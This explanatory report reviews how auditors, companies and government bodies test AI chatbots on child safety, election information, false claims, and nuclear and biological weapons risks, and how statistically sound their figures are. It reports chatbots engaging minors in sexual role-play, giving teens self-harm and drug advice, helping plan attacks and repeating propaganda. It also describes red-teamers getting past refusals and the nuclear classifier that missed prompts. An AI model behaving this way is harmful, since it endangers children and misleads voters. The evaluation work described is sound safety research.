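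Meta's reply to a similar investigation shows why the rate matters. In April 2025 the Wall Street Journal found that Meta's chatbots would engage in sexual role-play with accounts registered to minors, according to Axios' *Mixed messages on AI for teens* (2025). A Meta spokesperson estimated that sexual content made up less than 0.02% of what its AI products shared with users under 18 over 30 days. Meta also stopped people from creating AI characters under 18.

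The newspaper's findings and Meta's estimate could both be correct, because the newspaper showed what could happen if a child took a conversation in that direction and Meta estimated how often it did happen. Even a rate that low means many such conversations on services as large as Instagram and WhatsApp. The estimate would be too low if Meta's systems failed to recognise some sexual content, or if it left out children who had registered as adults.

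The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, tested ChatGPT in 2025 by having researchers pose as three 13-year-olds, each with 20 questions fixed in advance (Vilcarino, 2025, *Researchers Posed as a Teen in Crisis*). The questions covered self-harm and suicide, eating disorders, and substance abuse. The group then repeated its questions on a larger scale and classed more than half of 1,200 responses as dangerous (O'Brien and Ortutay, 2025, *Study says ChatGPT giving teens dangerous advice on drugs, alcohol and suicide*). ChatGPT usually gave a warning before the harmful detail, so a test that looked only for warnings would have missed most of the harmful responses.

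Fixed questions make the test easier to repeat, but the 1,200 responses came from just 60 questions, an average of 20 each. The "more than half" figure therefore applies to those questions, not to teenagers' conversations in general. OpenAI replied that it was still improving how ChatGPT responds in sensitive situations, but did not directly address the findings.

The same group later worked with CNN to test ten chatbots in November and December 2025, giving each the same 18 scenarios from accounts that posed as 13-year-old boys planning violent attacks. Eight of the ten were willing to help, and only Claude reliably discouraged the supposed attackers, according to Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds*. Using the same scenarios makes it harder for a company to blame the questions when a rival handled them well.

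Common Sense Media, an American organisation that reviews technology for families, publishes overall ratings. It tested Grok's app, website and X account using accounts representing ages 13 to 17, and rated the risk "unacceptable" (Common Sense Media, 2026). It found that Grok's companion characters would engage in erotic role-play with teenage users. It had earlier judged Meta AI's risks unacceptable, partly because the assistant missed clear signs of self-harm. These ratings are useful to parents choosing an app, but engineers need the conversations the ratings are based on.

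When Common Sense Media rated Google's Gemini chatbot "high risk", Google complained that the reviewers had not shared their exact questions. According to Samaa TV's *Shocking report labels Google Gemini high risk for kids*, the company also suggested that some of the criticism concerned features unavailable to minors, but it admitted that some responses had not worked as intended and added safeguards. The complaint about the questions is reasonable, because a developer cannot easily fix a fault it cannot reproduce. But a developer that receives every question can fix those answers and leave the general weakness in place. An auditor could avoid this by sharing most of its questions privately and keeping some back for a retest.

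All of these audits depend on adults imitating children, but real children may write differently and give up or change the subject sooner. Basing the invented children on real conversations, as ParentsTogether Action did, reduces this problem but does not eliminate it.

### What developers have promised and reported

Audits do not show what a developer tested before release. For child safety, the main public record of that testing comes from the Safety by Design commitments, which Thorn drew up with the non-profit All Tech Is Human. Ten companies, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, agreed to them in April 2024, and the image company Invoke joined that July. In the text published by Thorn (2024), the companies commit to keeping abuse material out of training data, helping investigators recognise AI-made images, and assessing models before hosting them. They also promised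 to publish their progress.

The companies agreed to carry out regular "stress testing" throughout development, "within the bounds of law", to check whether a model can produce abuse material, and to use the results to improve their models. The commitment sets no minimum number of tests and no standard for passing, so a company could keep it with a very small testing programme, particularly if its lawyers took a narrow view of what the law allows.

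*Safety by Design* (Portnoff and Simpson, 2025) collects the companies' accounts of the first year. Google reported writing more than 19,000 adversarial requests, with help from specialists and intelligence reports, and evaluating more than 700,000 responses in 2024. Anthropic reported testing all its models and said results from in-house and outside experts had sometimes led it to change its usage rules and filters. Meta tested for violations close to CSAM and said federal law limited its testing. OpenAI described several kinds of testing without giving figures.

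Other companies had done less or had different duties. Metaphysic, which makes AI video for film studios, had run two trial exercises but did not red team regularly. Mistral AI relied on automated tests of text and planned to expand its red teaming. Amazon, Microsoft and Stability AI referred readers to their own published reports.

These accounts describe how much testing the companies did, but not how often their models failed. Google's 700,000 responses could include ten serious failures or 10,000. Thorn did not audit any of the information, and it could easily mislead readers. Mistral AI, for example, reported that it had checked 100% of its datasets for child sexual abuse and exploitation material, but a footnote says the check was a filter for adult content. Such a filter may miss abuse images that look different from commercial pornography and exploitative pictures that contain no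 nudity.

The reports can also make a company's safety work look more complete than it is. Civitai, which hosts models made by other people, said it had no models of its own to test, and Portnoff and Simpson found no gap in its work under the testing commitment. But the harm to a child depicted in an abuse image is much the same whether Civitai built the model or only distributed it. As of January 2025, the company still had to start assessing new models before hosting them and check those already on its site, according to the quarterly updates in Thorn (2025).

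After the first year, Thorn's *Safety by Design* (2025) argued for more outside testing because independent assessments find problems that internal teams miss. It called for partnerships with public bodies so that testers can work lawfully, and described a draft technical standard for child protection in AI that was about to go to a vote. Thorn hopes that such standards will allow outside audits, which would be a considerable improvement on self-reporting by companies. As of August 2026, Thorn's page of progress reports still listed only one annual report.

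### Bringing tests closer to real offending

Even a lawful and well-run test may not resemble what offenders do. Better evidence of their methods is split among AI companies, reporting hotlines and the police.

By January 2025, Civitai had detected more than 252,000 requests that broke its child safety rules since joining the commitments, and had removed 183 models made to produce abuse images. Its testers could study those requests instead of imagining what an offender might try. Testers at another company usually could not study them, even though the same people may use both services.

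A hotline such as NCMEC is well placed to connect these records because it receives reports from many companies. Thorn wants the reports to state whether an image is AI-made, altered or unaltered, and to include the requests and the model involved when the company knows them. Thorn's aim is to help police find real victims sooner, but the same details could improve testing. A hotline could tell developers which tactics were becoming more common without passing on any image or identifying anyone. Kale and colleagues also urge researchers and AI companies to work with hotlines and the police on safeguards and evaluation.

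Some cooperation of this kind already exists for detecting abuse images. In November 2026 OpenAI released a free tool for vetted organisations, which NCMEC helped train and evaluate. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026) reports that OpenAI estimates the tool would flag 48% fewer uploaded images than its existing one while finding about as many abusive ones. The tool can also indicate whether an image may be AI-made, which would help hotlines produce the more detailed records Thorn wants. It does not test whether a model can generate abuse images.

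Companies also share information through Lantern, a programme run by the industry group Tech Coalition. Tech Coalition's *Tech industry more than doubles child safety improvements in 2025* (2026) credits it with more than 350,000 actions against accounts, web addresses and content, and OpenAI recently joined the programme. A warning about an account helps another company remove an offender, but testers would find it more useful to know what the person had asked a model to do and whether it had worked.

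Shared records would still give a skewed picture because they contain only detected attempts, and many of those will be requests that the safeguards already block. Someone who runs a downloaded model at home leaves no record with its developer. Police can uncover some of such people's methods when they seize a computer, and charities that work with people who have offended, or who fear they might, may hear about others. OpenAI consulted one of these charities, the Lucy Faithfull Foundation, about ChatGPT's new warnings to people looking for abuse material. Developers could also ask such charities to review their test requests.

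## Testing chatbots on elections and false claims

Election testing faces none of the legal obstacles that limit child safety testing. Anyone can ask a chatbot when voter registration closes, check the reply against the official rule and publish both. Outside groups have therefore produced many more results on elections than on child safety, mostly without help from developers. The failure rates they report range from 0% to 90%, largely because they asked different questions and defined failure differently.

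### Election officials test five models in 2024

In January 2024, election officials spent a day at Columbia University asking AI models the kinds of questions that voters ask. The organisers, the AI Democracy Projects, were a collaboration between the news outlet Proof News and a research laboratory at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. *Seeking Reliable Election Information?* (Angwin, Nelson and Palta, 2024) describes the method and results.

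More than 40 people took part, including state and local officials from both main parties, AI researchers, election scholars and journalists. They worked in small teams, using software that sent each question to five models at once: Anthropic's Claude 2, Google's Gemini Pro, OpenAI's GPT-4, Meta's Llama 2 and Mistral's Mixtral. The organisers took many of the questions from the help pages of election offices and tied them to places the officials knew, and the participants added their own. The questions were not meant to trick the models.

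Team members then voted on whether each answer was inaccurate, incomplete, harmful or biased. "Harmful" covered anything that might interfere with a person's rights, such as wrongly telling people that they could not vote. The teams rated 130 answers, 26 from each of the five models. Majorities judged 51% of the answers inaccurate, 40% harmful, 38% incomplete and 13% biased. GPT-4 had the lowest share of inaccurate answers, at 19%, compared with nearly half for Claude and more than 60% for the other three. Developers have since replaced all five models, so these rates do not describe current ones.

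All five answers to a question about how to register to vote in Nevada were wrong. Four gave a deadline weeks before the election and left out that Nevada lets people register on election day. The fifth, from Llama 2, included same-day registration but wrongly listed proof of residency as a requirement, when a driving licence or other identification is enough. Nevada's secretary of state, Francisco Aguilar, who was one of the testers, said that anyone who used the chatbot close to the election "would have never voted".

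A general tester could easily have accepted those answers, which were long, set out four to six steps and gave the kind of deadline that many other states have. The rule is public, so a careful layperson could have found it, but Aguilar knew at once what was missing without looking it up. On one team only the election officials voted, apparently because the others felt they did not know the subject well enough. This is slight evidence for using specialists, though the organisers had no separate group of lay raters to compare them with.

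### How precise the 2024 figures are

If the 130 answers are treated as independent, the 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the share of inaccurate answers and n is the number of answers. With p at one half and n at 130, the margin is about 9 percentage points, so the true share could plausibly be from 42% to 60%, compared with the measured 51%. With 26 answers per model, the margin for each model is about 19 points.

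GPT-4 gave five wrong answers out of 26, which is consistent with a true error rate of 9% to 38%. The plausible range for the three worst models starts higher, at about 43%. GPT-4 was therefore probably better than those three on questions like these, but Angwin and colleagues point out that the order of the three is not meaningful.

The answers were not independent, because all five models faced the same questions and could all get a hard one wrong, as they did with the Nevada question. If answers to the same question had a correlation of 0.3, the margin of error on the overall figure would grow by a factor of √(1 + 4 × 0.3), or about 1.5, to 13 points. Seven of the 26 questions were also versions of "Where do I vote?" for different postcodes. Gemini got six of those seven wrong, so it might have scored better on a test with fewer of them.

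These margins of error don't account for the choice of questions. Nobody outside the companies knows what voters usually ask chatbots, so no outside group could have drawn a representative sample. The raters could also see which model had written each answer, which may have influenced their votes.

### Developer interfaces and public chatbots

The software accessed the models through application programming interfaces (APIs), which programmers use to build a model into their own products. Meta said this made the analysis "meaningless", because the public would use its chatbot, Meta AI, not Llama 2. The company said it had asked Meta AI the same questions and that most responses directed people to official sources. Google also said its API might perform differently from its chatbot.

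Angwin and colleagues accepted that the chatbots might do better or worse, but replied that many apps run on these interfaces, so voters may be using the models without knowing it. They added that researchers routinely test models this way. Meta had also advertised Llama 2's safety testing when it released the model.

Meta was right that the study could not show how well Meta AI performed. But "meaningless" is too strong, since public services such as Poe offered Llama 2 to their users. The objection is stronger when a company adds a safeguard only to its chatbot. For instance, Anthropic began trying out a TurboVote banner shortly after the test, and it did not appear through the API. A test through the API would miss that protection, but a test of the chatbot might hide how often the model itself is wrong, so testers would ideally do both.

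### Chatbots before the 2026 midterms

Chatbots can now look up current rules on the web, so the 2024 results are a poor guide to how they perform today. CSIS's *Will LLMs Help or Hinder the Democratic Process?* cites a survey in which only 9% of respondents intended to use AI models to research the midterms, though that could still mean millions of people in the United States.

The most detailed audit came from the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), which had helped Anthropic test Claude on elections in 2024. For *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026), ISD researchers asked six models 20 questions about each of ten states in June 2026, in English and Spanish, and collected 2,400 replies. Three-quarters of the questions were ones an ordinary voter might ask. Current and former election officials advised on these questions, and ISD wrote a full answer to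 each from official sources before grading began. An AI model checked the replies against ISD's answers, and seven analysts made the final judgements.

GPT-5.5 gave accurate and complete answers to 89% of the ordinary questions in English, and Gemini 3.5 Flash to 84%. Grok 4.3, Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Meta's Muse Spark scored between 61% and 66%. With 150 answers per model, chance could explain the gap between the top two and the order of the other four, but not the gap between the two groups. The average fell from 71% in English to 55% in Spanish, mostly because answers left out details voters would need.

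Anthropic found that Sonnet 4.6 started a web search on 95% of the company's questions about the midterms. In ISD's test, about a third of the same model's answers were wrong, outdated or incomplete. The two sets of questions were different, but the comparison suggests that a model can search often and still give many poor answers.

Many of the errors concerned rules that had recently changed. Arizona voters whose ballot signatures do not match the records have five calendar days after the election to fix the problem, but five of the six models gave an older deadline of five business days. In 2026 the correct deadline was Sunday 8 November and the older one would have been Tuesday 10 November, so a voter who relied on the chatbot could have been two days late. A court ruled in 2025 that a missing or wrong date on the envelope could not invalidate a Pennsylvania postal ballot, but each of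 the six models gave the old rule in at least one language.

ISD deliberately chose states with changing or disputed rules, so the error rates it found are probably higher than a national average would be. It also asked each question only once and used APIs for every model except Meta's. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have released stronger models since June, and these may do better.

Simpler questions produced much better results. States United's *AI and Elections* reports two rounds of tests in which ChatGPT and the AI summaries in Google's search results were asked questions such as when a state's primary takes place. In autumn 2025, 8.2% of ChatGPT's answers and 6.9% of Google's contained an error. In early 2026, the researchers found no errors in 402 responses. But Google had stopped writing summaries for many election questions partway through, and at least 79 of the 402 responses were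 bare lists of links, which could not contain a wrong deadline. ChatGPT still wrote full answers, so its lack of errors is more impressive. Even so, it left out candidates in 88.9% of its answers about races for governor and mentioned the state's official election website in only 39.4% of its responses.

Two other audits covered more than voting procedures. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute at New York University, asked chatbots about election conspiracy theories. Lawrence Norden, who co-wrote the study, discussed the results with Hendrix in *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms* (2026). The company Forum AI asked four chatbots more than 3,100 questions about politics and other news. According to its *Introducing NewsBench*, Forum AI graded the answers with AI judges that it had adjusted until they agreed with a consensus of experts 86% of the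 time. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) gives the share of election answers in Forum AI's test that contained factual errors.

| Audit | What counted as a failure | Share of answers |
|---|---|---|
| States United, early 2026 | A factual error | 0% |
| de la Fuente and colleagues, ordinary questions in English | Outdated or inaccurate information | 12% |
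| de la Fuente and colleagues, ordinary questions in English | The above, or an incomplete or unclear answer | 29% |
| Brennan Center, in Hendrix | A factual error | About 33% |
| Brennan Center, in Hendrix | A factual error or a bad citation | About 50% |
| Forum AI, election questions | A factual error | Nearly 36% |
| Forum AI, election questions | A factual error, a partisan lean or a poor choice of source | 90% |

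The 90% figure is easy to misread, because an accurate answer could fail Forum AI's test by citing a Chinese state newspaper. Anchor Change's *Voters are using AI to fact-check*, a newsletter post by one of Forum AI's experts, described the tools in its subtitle as "wrong 90% of the time". Forum AI's figure for factual errors is much lower, and it includes mistakes that would not affect anyone's vote.

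For a person who wants to know how to vote, the most relevant figures are ISD's 12% and the 13.9% from the study of seven chatbots that NPR reported. The two figures are close even though different people chose the questions, which suggests that roughly one answer in seven or eight is wrong or out of date. That is probably an improvement on January 2024, when the officials rejected half the answers, but the size of the improvement is unknown because nobody has put the 2024 questions to current models with the same kind of panel.

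There is less evidence from other countries. Reuters Institute's *How generative AI chatbots responded to questions and fact-checks* (2024) describes an investigation by two European non-profits, AI Forensics and AlgorithmWatch, into Microsoft's Copilot during the 2023 Swiss federal election and state elections in Hesse and Bavaria. They found a "systemic problem" of errors and evasive answers. *Evaluating Free AI Chatbots on Civic and Human-Rights Topics* (Dragomir, Autheman and colleagues, 2026) used experts from 15 countries, which is sensible because the rules differ so much from place to place. ISD's scores dropped for Spanish, so a chatbot that does well on American elections in English may not do as well elsewhere.

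### Tests that start from a false claim

Some specialists test whether chatbots repeat known falsehoods. According to Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025), NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, keeps a catalogue of claims it can prove are false. It regularly asks the leading chatbots about some that are spreading online.

*AI False Claims Monitor* (Talbot and Olson, 2025) describes a false claim from the June 2025 war between Israel and Iran. Social media users claimed that flight-tracking data showed a Chinese military cargo plane secretly flying to Iran. Six days after the story appeared, six of 11 chatbots repeated it as fact. Several established newspapers had also published it, so a chatbot that searched the web would have found apparently reliable support. NewsGuard examined the flight histories and asked the tracking company, which confirmed that no such plane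 had entered Iranian airspace. An AI judge working from the same search results as the chatbots might well have marked the false answers as correct.

NewsGuard's best-known finding, reported in *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025), is that chatbots repeated false claims in 35% of answers in August 2025, up from 18% a year earlier. Over the same period, the share of questions they declined to answer fell from 31% to zero. NewsGuard's monthly reports also used a broader "fail rate" that counted those non-answers as failures, which fell from 49% to 35%. The chatbots were repeating more false claims but also correcting more of them. The narrower rate is the better measure of harm because a refusal misleads nobody, but a chatbot could score perfectly on it by never discussing the news.

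Scores for individual chatbots are much less certain than the average. Euronews (2025) reported rates from 10% for Claude to 57% for Inflection's Pi in the August audit, with ChatGPT at 40%. NewsGuard's June audit had 30 answers per chatbot, and the August percentages are consistent with the same number. If August also had 30, the margin of error on ChatGPT's score is about 18 points either way. NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) reported that the average had fallen to just over 28% by January 2026, but that audit used only ten false claims and a slightly different list of chatbots.

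In July 2026 NewsGuard worked with the broadcaster NPR on a test of stories spread by Russia, China and Iran. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes two questions written about each of 15 stories, one neutral and one that assumed the story was true. Six chatbots debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time.

NPR also checked what people would have found with an ordinary search engine. It counted a page of results as a failure if the only relevant links repeated the falsehood. Chatbots left the false stories unchallenged less often than search results did, but the AI summaries at the top of search pages did so more often. A falsehood from a chatbot may therefore be no worse than what the same person would have read anyway.

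Chatbots do best against old and famous falsehoods. In ISD's midterms audit, they refuted the false or misleading claims in 91% of the leading questions in English and agreed with only about 1%. In the Brennan Center's tests, every chatbot disputed every conspiracy theory put to it, even under repeated questioning. An earlier hint of this came in 2024, when the only question for which every reviewer accepted all five answers was from an imagined voter who feared that the 2020 election had been stolen. Fact-checkers have written about that claim for years. But when ISD asked about a less familiar subject, "ballot harvesting" (collecting other people's postal ballots) in North Carolina, five of the six models failed to refute the misleading claim.

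### Why one audit found 33% and another 5%

The sharpest dispute about these rates concerns the Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin websites. In March 2025 NewsGuard reported that chatbots repeated the network's false claims in 33% of answers. It suggested that Russia was "grooming" the models by flooding the web with stories so that AI systems would absorb them.

A few weeks later, academics in Britain and Switzerland ran their own test, reported in *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025). They asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot and Grok the same 13 questions, four times each in Manchester and four times each in Bern. Only 21 of the 416 answers (5%) supported a false claim, and 34 cited a Pravda site, usually while warning that the claim was unproven or disputed.

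The academics' explanation is that chatbots struggle with data voids, subjects on which reliable sources have published little. Five of their questions came from NewsGuard, five concerned very specific claims that appeared only on Pravda sites, and three concerned well-known falsehoods the press had widely debunked. Nearly all the citations of Pravda came from the first two groups. If someone asks about an invented laboratory in a specific Armenian town, the only pages that mention it may be those where the false claim originated.

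A chatbot's failure rate can depend heavily on the mix of questions in the test. Suppose a chatbot repeats 2% of the well-known falsehoods it is asked about and 30% of the obscure ones. It will fail about 27% of the time if nine in ten questions are about obscure falsehoods, but only about 5% of the time if one in ten is. Both rates would be correct, but neither would measure how often ordinary users see false claims, because that depends on what those users ask.

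Obscure questions do not explain the whole gap, though. NewsGuard's five questions accounted for 160 of the 416 answers. Even if all 21 bad answers had come from those five, the failure rate on them would have been 13%, still far below 33%. The rest of the difference may come from which NewsGuard questions Alyukov and colleagues picked or which chatbots they tested. They also accuse NewsGuard of counting answers as failures when they repeated a claim only to flag it as disinformation. They could not confirm this because NewsGuard had not published its full list of questions or its scoring rules. Their own study has a weakness too, since all 416 answers came from just 13 questions.

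The wording of a question also changes the result. Another ISD study, *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025), tested four chatbots with questions about the war in Ukraine in five languages. The chatbots cited Russian state-linked sources 11% of the time when the question was neutral, 18% when it favoured Russia and 24% when it demanded evidence for a pro-Russian view. These figures measure citations, not false statements, so they are not comparable with NewsGuard's 33%. The study found only two links to the Pravda network in 300 answers, which supports the academics' view that the network's reach was limited.

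Chatbots' answers about elections also depend on how directly the question is asked. Utah asks postal voters to write four digits of an identification number on their ballot, but officials can check the signature instead if the digits are missing. When ISD asked about this rule directly, 10 of 12 answers mentioned the signature check. Across 36 answers to broader questions about voting by post, only nine mentioned the digits, and four of those explained the alternative. A tester who asked only the direct question would have thought the models knew the rule well.

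Google dismissed unwelcome results by telling NPR that the questions about foreign propaganda were "rare" and did not represent normal use. That is probably true, but NPR did not claim to measure what a typical user sees. Rarity is a poor objection to a test for weaknesses, because propagandists can create a data void on purpose by inventing a story that nobody else has covered. Alyukov and colleagues accept that propagandists can do this, so the two sides are closer than their headline figures suggest. The researchers also propose that AI companies publish aggregated data on how people use chatbots, which would show how often such questions come up.

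### Questions without an agreed answer

Election specialists who disagree about an answer often can't settle the matter with a test, as chemists in principle can when they disagree about whether a procedure works. At the Columbia event, most of the experts rating an answer called it inaccurate in 51% of cases, and at least one did in 63%. The teams disagreed most about bias. When someone asked how to vote by text message in California, Mixtral began its reply with "¡Hablo español!" ("I speak Spanish!"), and two of the four raters called that biased.

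Some of the disagreement is about when a chatbot should take a side. When asked whether there was voter fraud in Georgia, Claude replied that "reasonable people can disagree in good faith". The panel called this extremely harmful because official reviews had repeatedly upheld the 2020 result. In Forum AI's test, a chatbot could fail for taking a side on whether voter identification laws protect or threaten democracy. The two standards are compatible if the first question is about facts and the second is about values. But a voter who believes the election was stolen will not accept that the Georgia question is purely factual, and may see the panel's verdict as biased.

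Accusations of bias can be hard to answer because testers have to decide what counts as neutral. Forum AI found that all of Claude's partisan failures on election questions leaned left, while 76% of Grok's leaned right. Its bipartisan panel was a reasonable precaution, but a consensus between two parties may still favour the views they share. A chatbot's agreement with that consensus also reveals little about how much the experts disagreed before they reached it. Statement's *The Chatbots Reply to Their Critics* asked the chatbots themselves about the experts' biases.

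Testers can make such complaints easier to judge by reporting factual errors separately from political lean, hiding model names from raters and publishing every question and answer. The AI Democracy Projects released their full data, so sceptics can remove disputed questions and recalculate the results. NewsGuard has a commercial reason to keep its catalogue private, and a practical one, since developers could train their models on a published list. But it also benefits commercially from showing that false claims are a serious problem, so outsiders need a way to check its scoring.

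The correct answers to factual questions about elections can change. ISD's answer key was correct for June 2026, but a new law or court ruling could make part of it wrong by November. Testers usually check answers against government websites, but Norden told Hendrix that many of the broken links in the Brennan Center's test led to federal pages that the Trump administration had removed. He also worried about what chatbots should do if a formerly trusted agency began publishing false information about elections. Local officials may be the best remaining check, although they can also be accused of partisanship.

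Voters also ask chatbots questions that can't be graded against an answer key. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) described a liberal Democrat who asked Claude how to vote strategically in the Los Angeles mayoral primary to stop Spencer Pratt, a Republican. Claude advised her to vote for the incumbent, Karen Bass, rather than Nithya Raman. An election official could check whether Claude had described the voting system correctly, but would have no special authority to judge the advice.

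## Government experts and secret knowledge in weapons testing

The law may forbid a nuclear weapons specialist to tell a chatbot's developer why an answer is dangerous, whereas an election official who notices a wrong voting deadline can show the developer the correct one. The specialist recognises a dangerous answer because of years of secret work, and the developer's staff usually lack the security clearance to hear the explanation. Even telling the company "that part is right" can leak a secret by confirming it.

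A test question precise enough to show what a model knows about weapon design may itself contain secret information, so officials cannot type it into a system that a company's engineers can read. If testing reveals a fault, the company may have to fix it without knowing exactly what it is.

Anthropic started with biology, where the problem is milder because much of the relevant science is published in journals and many of the people who understand it work outside government.

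### Anthropic's biosecurity testing in 2023

Anthropic's *Frontier threats red teaming for AI safety* (2023) describes a six-month trial project in which the company spent more than 150 hours with "top biosecurity experts", whom it did not name. The experts and the company first worked out which information would be dangerous, how someone might combine it and how accurate it would have to be. One alarming answer is rarely enough to cause harm, which usually takes many correct pieces of information. The experts then learned how to get past the model's refusals, using a secure connection without the public product's monitoring.

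They found that the models of the time could sometimes produce detailed, accurate knowledge at an expert level. This was infrequent in most but not all of the areas they studied, and larger models seemed more capable. Anthropic concluded that a model without safeguards could speed up the misuse of biology compared with the internet alone, and could let people do things they otherwise could not. It thought these effects were probably small in 2023 but might become a real danger within two or three years. Changes to training reduced harmful output, and filters made it harder to collect all the necessary information. Anthropic added both to its public model.

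The forecast looks reasonable in hindsight, since several developers now say their tests cannot rule out a high risk of biological misuse. But the published evidence for it was thin. Anthropic considered the details too sensitive to release, so readers could not tell which areas were worrying or how often the model gave expert answers. Anthropic also judged, rather than measured, how the model compared with the internet, and listed an experiment comparing models with search engines as future work. It asked for impartial third parties that could protect sensitive information to take on this kind of testing.

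### Taking the model to the secrets

To test for nuclear weapons risks, Anthropic turned to the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the US Department of Energy agency that looks after the country's nuclear weapons. NNSA staff began red teaming Claude 3 Sonnet in April 2024, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024). They worked in a top secret environment, which Anthropic believed was a first for a leading AI model. The pilot later covered Claude 3.5 Sonnet and was due to run until February 2025.

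Running the model inside a classified system lets officials ask about secret facts and compare the answers with secret documents without revealing them to anyone who lacks clearance. But the findings may also be secret. If the testers discovered that a model could correctly complete one step in designing a weapon, they might be allowed to tell Anthropic that it had a problem with nuclear weapons but not which answer had worried them. Anthropic could then guess what to block, or it could block nuclear physics altogether, which would hinder engineering students and hospital physicists.

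### A classifier built from a shareable list

After a year of testing, the NNSA shared some of what it had learned by giving Anthropic a list of signs that distinguish worrying conversations about weapons from ordinary ones about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. Officials wrote the list at a level of secrecy that allowed Anthropic's staff to read it. Anthropic used it to build a classifier, a program that labels conversations automatically. The list works roughly like the hashes used to detect child abuse images, which also help a company recognise material it is not allowed to hold.

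The NNSA had secrets to keep and Anthropic had users' conversations to protect, so they tested the classifier on invented conversations. The NNSA supplied some examples and Anthropic generated more from them, for a total of over 300 according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. Anthropic ran these through the classifier and sent the results to the NNSA, whose staff checked them against the correct labels. Anthropic then revised the classifier and repeated the process. This let officials correct a wrong label without explaining the secret reason for the correction.

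Anthropic reported that in preliminary testing the classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful prompts, flagged none of the harmless ones, and labelled 96.2% of all prompts correctly. Since there were no false alarms, every mistake was a harmful prompt that the classifier missed. These missed prompts were 5.2% of the harmful prompts and 3.8% of all prompts, so about 73% of the prompts (3.8 ÷ 5.2) must have been harmful. If there were 300 prompts, about 219 were harmful and 81 were harmless.

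Eighty-one harmless prompts are too few to show that false alarms are rare. With no false alarms in 81 tests, the 95% upper bound on the false alarm rate is about 3.6%, and a much lower rate could still make most flags wrong. Suppose one in 1,000 conversations about nuclear subjects is harmful and the classifier wrongly flags 1% of the others. Among a million such conversations, it would catch about 948 of the 1,000 harmful ones and wrongly flag about 9,990 harmless ones, so fewer than one flag in ten would be correct.

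The classifier did raise false alarms once Anthropic began using it on a share of real conversations. When events in the Middle East put nuclear weapons in the news, it flagged conversations that were only about the news. A second tool, which reviews several flagged conversations together, correctly identified these as harmless. Anthropic acknowledged that real conversations are often ambiguous in ways that invented ones do not capture.

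The 94.8% detection rate measures only how well the classifier learned the NNSA's idea of a threat, because the agency supplied both the list and the examples behind the test prompts. The test could not reveal threats that the agency had overlooked or had left off the list to protect secrets. Anthropic also does not say whether it calculated the final figures on new prompts or on some it had already used to improve the classifier, which would inflate the score. In live use, the classifier caught prompts from Anthropic's red teamers, who did not know it was running. This was encouraging, but their prompts were deliberately concerning, and someone seeking help with a weapon might take more care to sound innocent.

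Even so, the method is a sensible way to handle a problem that neither side could have solved alone. Anthropic said it would share its approach with the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, so that other developers could build similar classifiers with the NNSA.

### What the American and British institutes receive and return

Two government bodies test models more broadly. Britain set up its AI Security Institute after an international summit on AI safety in 2023. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), began as the US AI Safety Institute. CAISI is small, but it can borrow specialists from elsewhere in government through the TRAINS Taskforce. When NIST announced the taskforce in 2024, its subjects included nuclear, radiological, chemical and biological security, and its members included the Department of Defense.

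*Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (Anthropic, 2025) gives the fullest description of what the two institutes receive. Anthropic gave them several versions of its models, ranging from completely unprotected to having every safeguard in place, and prototypes of new safeguards before release. It also gave them documents explaining how the safeguards were designed, which weaknesses it already knew about and exactly which requests it wanted to block. The institutes could see the scores that the safeguards gave each conversation. Access continued for about a year, and at critical times the teams were in touch every day.

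In return, the institutes reported weaknesses in the safeguards before and after release, and Anthropic fixed them. They also advised the company on what evidence it needed to support its view of the risks, and on how to monitor its products and respond to problems. Anthropic said long cooperation helped outside teams find more complex faults than a single test would.

Testers with this much access can see a safeguard's design and its scores, which a criminal cannot, so some of the weaknesses they found might have taken an outsider far longer to discover. A developer should still want to know about them, since real attackers are more numerous and have no deadline. But the access also creates a risk. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, warns that sensitive details about models could make the federal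 systems that hold them a target.

This account of the benefits also comes from a company that wants to stay on good terms with both governments. It omits how many weaknesses the institutes found and how much harder the repaired safeguards were to defeat. SecureBio's report on GPT-6.2 Astra is better evidence that a fix worked, because it includes refusal rates from before and after it.

### Agreements and orders in 2026

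On 5 May 2026, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, CAISI had also renegotiated its existing partnerships. The Congressional Research Service names OpenAI and Anthropic as the companies with earlier agreements. CAISI had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of still-unreleased models. Developers often gave it versions with their safeguards reduced or removed. The new agreements support testing in classified environments.

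A month later, President Trump created a separate programme through an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which told agencies to develop a classified benchmark for models' cyber abilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic spying and defends secret networks, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing such a model to other trusted partners. The order says it does not authorise any compulsory licensing or approval of new models.

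The benchmark covers only cyber abilities, so a model that was poor at hacking but excellent at helping with biological weapons could fall outside the programme, although CAISI might still test it under its own agreements. The Congressional Research Service adds that a voluntary scheme will have gaps if major developers stay out, the government defines the covered models too narrowly, or the review period is too short to find the risks.

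People outside the programme cannot easily judge how large those gaps are. The White House completed the framework by its 1 August deadline but would not disclose its contents, who had seen it or when companies would use it, according to *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026). That month, the NSA's deputy director told an audience the agency wanted access to "all" models but did not name the participating companies, according to *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026). The framework was still secret on 10 September, when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

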